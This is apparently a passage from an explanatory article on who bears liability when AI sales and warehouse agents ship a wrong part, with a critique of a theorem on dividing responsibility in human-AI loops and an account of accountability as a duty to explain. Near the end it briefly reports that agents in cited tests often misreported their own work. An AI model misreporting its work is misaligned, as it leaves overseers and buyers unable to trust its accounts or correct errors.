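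Under the directive, only people can claim, not firms. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for financial loss alone or for property used only for professional purposes. If a faulty part floods a home, the residents can claim from the part's manufacturer, but a customer whose plant is flooded must rely on its contract or on other law. The residents might also have a claim against the developer of the seller's agent if a defect in the software caused the wrong part to end up in their home.

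### Who pays for the wrong part

Suppose the seller's agent ships 500 parts that fit a different pump. The seller would normally be liable because it promised one part and delivered another. In English and American law, the buyer generally does not have to prove that the seller was careless, so it does not need to find out why the agent made the error. The seller may owe a refund or replacement parts, and compensation for losses such as a stopped production line.

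The seller could then try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on their contract, and software suppliers often limit their liability to a fraction of what such an error can cost. The seller may bear most of the loss even if it used the software as instructed.

Different errors lead to different results, and the firms can change some of them in advance:

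| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What the buyer and seller can agree |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent shipped the wrong part | The seller | A cap on damages, or a chance to replace the parts first |
| The buyer's agent ordered the wrong part | The buyer | A right to return the parts for a fee |
| The order fitted two different parts | Depends on how a court reads the order | An exact part number, or an expert who decides |
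| The seller's agent quoted $40 instead of $10,000 | Unclear if a language model accepted | A right to cancel within a day if the price is less than half the list price |
| The wrong part flooded a home | One or more of the firms involved | How to share the cost, but not whether the residents can claim |

Quoine's customers lacked a right to cancel of this kind. It would help with obvious errors without letting either firm abandon an order just because it found a better offer.

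Firms can also agree on a procedure for attributing orders, and Article 7 gives that procedure priority. For example, the buyer and seller could agree that only orders signed with a particular key count. The buyer would then not have to pay for an order from an impostor without the key. But if a thief stole the key, the procedure might make the buyer responsible for the thief's order. The contract should therefore also cover stolen keys and how quickly each side must report them.

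A contract between two agents can shift losses only between the parties it binds. It cannot make the language model's developer pay unless the developer agreed to. The residents also keep their rights under the directive, which forbids companies to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. Even if the contract makes the seller liable, the seller may not have the money to pay.

### An impossibility theorem about accountability

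Many errors involve more than one agent. A sales agent might shorten a part number, a warehouse agent might guess the missing digits, and a manager might approve the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem that it can be impossible to divide responsibility properly in such a group. They require any division to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Attributability: only those who helped cause an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
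- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability they would have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach a set minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a manager's correction to a sales agent might change what the agent sends to a warehouse agent, which in turn affects what the manager sees. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each AI agent acts partly in ways a human would approve and partly on its own, and that the loop settles into a single stable state.

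They measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.875 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.7. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, and let n be the number of members, including people. The argument has three steps:

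1. No member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what the AI agents do is unpredictable to everyone else.
2. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ).
3. The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible if n(1 − Λ) < 1, or equivalently if Λ > 1 − 1/n.

In a loop of one manager and two agents, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three members can take at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves 10% that nobody can take. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, more audits would help only if they also made the agents less autonomous.

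### Does the theorem describe real groups?

The foreseeability axiom conflicts with how courts assign liability, even when no AI is involved. Suppose a warehouse worker leaves a crate unsecured, knowing that it has a 1% chance of falling, and it falls on someone. Under the axiom, the worker bears at most 1% of the responsibility, and if nobody else was involved, the other 99% belongs to no one. Courts instead ask whether harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable, and a careless worker or their employer can owe full compensation for an unlikely accident.

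Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that a proper division always exists below the threshold, but they assume that the members' probabilities for the outcome add up to at least 1. That assumption fails for rare accidents, which are often the ones that lead to lawsuits.

The first step of the argument also has a gap, because an outcome can be easy to predict even for someone who knows little about the other agents. If orders arrive late 95% of the time whatever the agents do, anyone can predict a late order with 95% confidence. The limit on foresight includes an outcome's ordinary probability in part of the proof, but the final version leaves it out. The theorem therefore doesn't follow for outcomes that are common regardless of the agents' actions.

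The theorem concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, but real groups are also less isolated than that. A firm outside the loop can choose the model, restrict its tools or switch it off. Courts can hold that firm liable without working out exactly what each agent contributed. They can also hold several parties each liable for the whole loss, a practice that Tibebu and Shemtaga cite as a precedent for sharing accountability across a group.

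Even a division that satisfies all four axioms may do little for the buyer. If Λ is 0.6, a loop with one manager and two agents is below the threshold, but the manager can take at most 40% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 60% with software that has no money. Adding members also raises the threshold, to 0.9 for a loop of ten, although it is usually harder to hold anyone accountable in a larger group.

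Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples of present-day systems both fall below the threshold, which is about 0.67 for each. A hospital with three AI agents has a Λ of 0.175, and a group of trading agents has a Λ of 0.621. The trading group crosses the threshold only when the researchers increase its autonomy. They invented these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured Λ in a working system. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency.

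Feedback loops can still make it hard to find what caused an error, and each party may blame the others. But the theorem does not show that firms or courts will be unable to hold anyone accountable.

### Accountability as a duty to explain

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) treats accountability as a relationship in which one party can require another to explain its actions. The party that did the work gives an account, the two sides discuss it, and the party that asked for the account makes a judgment. Possible remedies are correcting the error, compensating the victim, punishing whoever was responsible, or changing the system to prevent the error from recurring. Neither the process nor the remedies require dividing blame into shares that add up to 100%.

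In their fictional example, a robot delivering supplies after an earthquake makes way for a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that was not on its map. The delay harms people waiting for the supplies. A human operator questions both robots and learns that the delivery robot was allowed to request a new map only if its current one was at least a day old. The map was two hours old, so the robot had followed its rules. The operator shortens the limit to one hour, sends the supplies by air and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so they can fly more often.

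A few days later, several drones fail because of the missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a technician. A new rule requires operators to do so. The questioning improves the system even when no robot did anything wrong, and it identifies the person whose decision caused the failures. The example shows how the process should work, but Cranefield and Oren did not build or test the process.

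To explain the wrong pump part, the seller's agents would need records of what they knew at each decision, which options they considered, why they chose one and what happened. The buyer could then ask where the part number changed. Cranefield and Oren point out that it is hard to decide in advance which records will matter, and that they may contain other customers' private information. A full log may also be too long for a person to use, while a summary might omit the important step.

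The agents' explanations would also need to be checked against records from other systems, because the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests often misreported their own work.

A supervisor can demand an explanation from agents within the same organization, but a buyer normally has no such power over a supplier's agents. The pump contract could give the buyer this power by requiring the seller to keep its logs for a year and answer questions within two days. It could also make the seller responsible for every agent and subcontractor it uses. The buyer could then recover its loss from the seller before the firms behind the sales, warehouse and shipping agents had agreed on who changed the part number.
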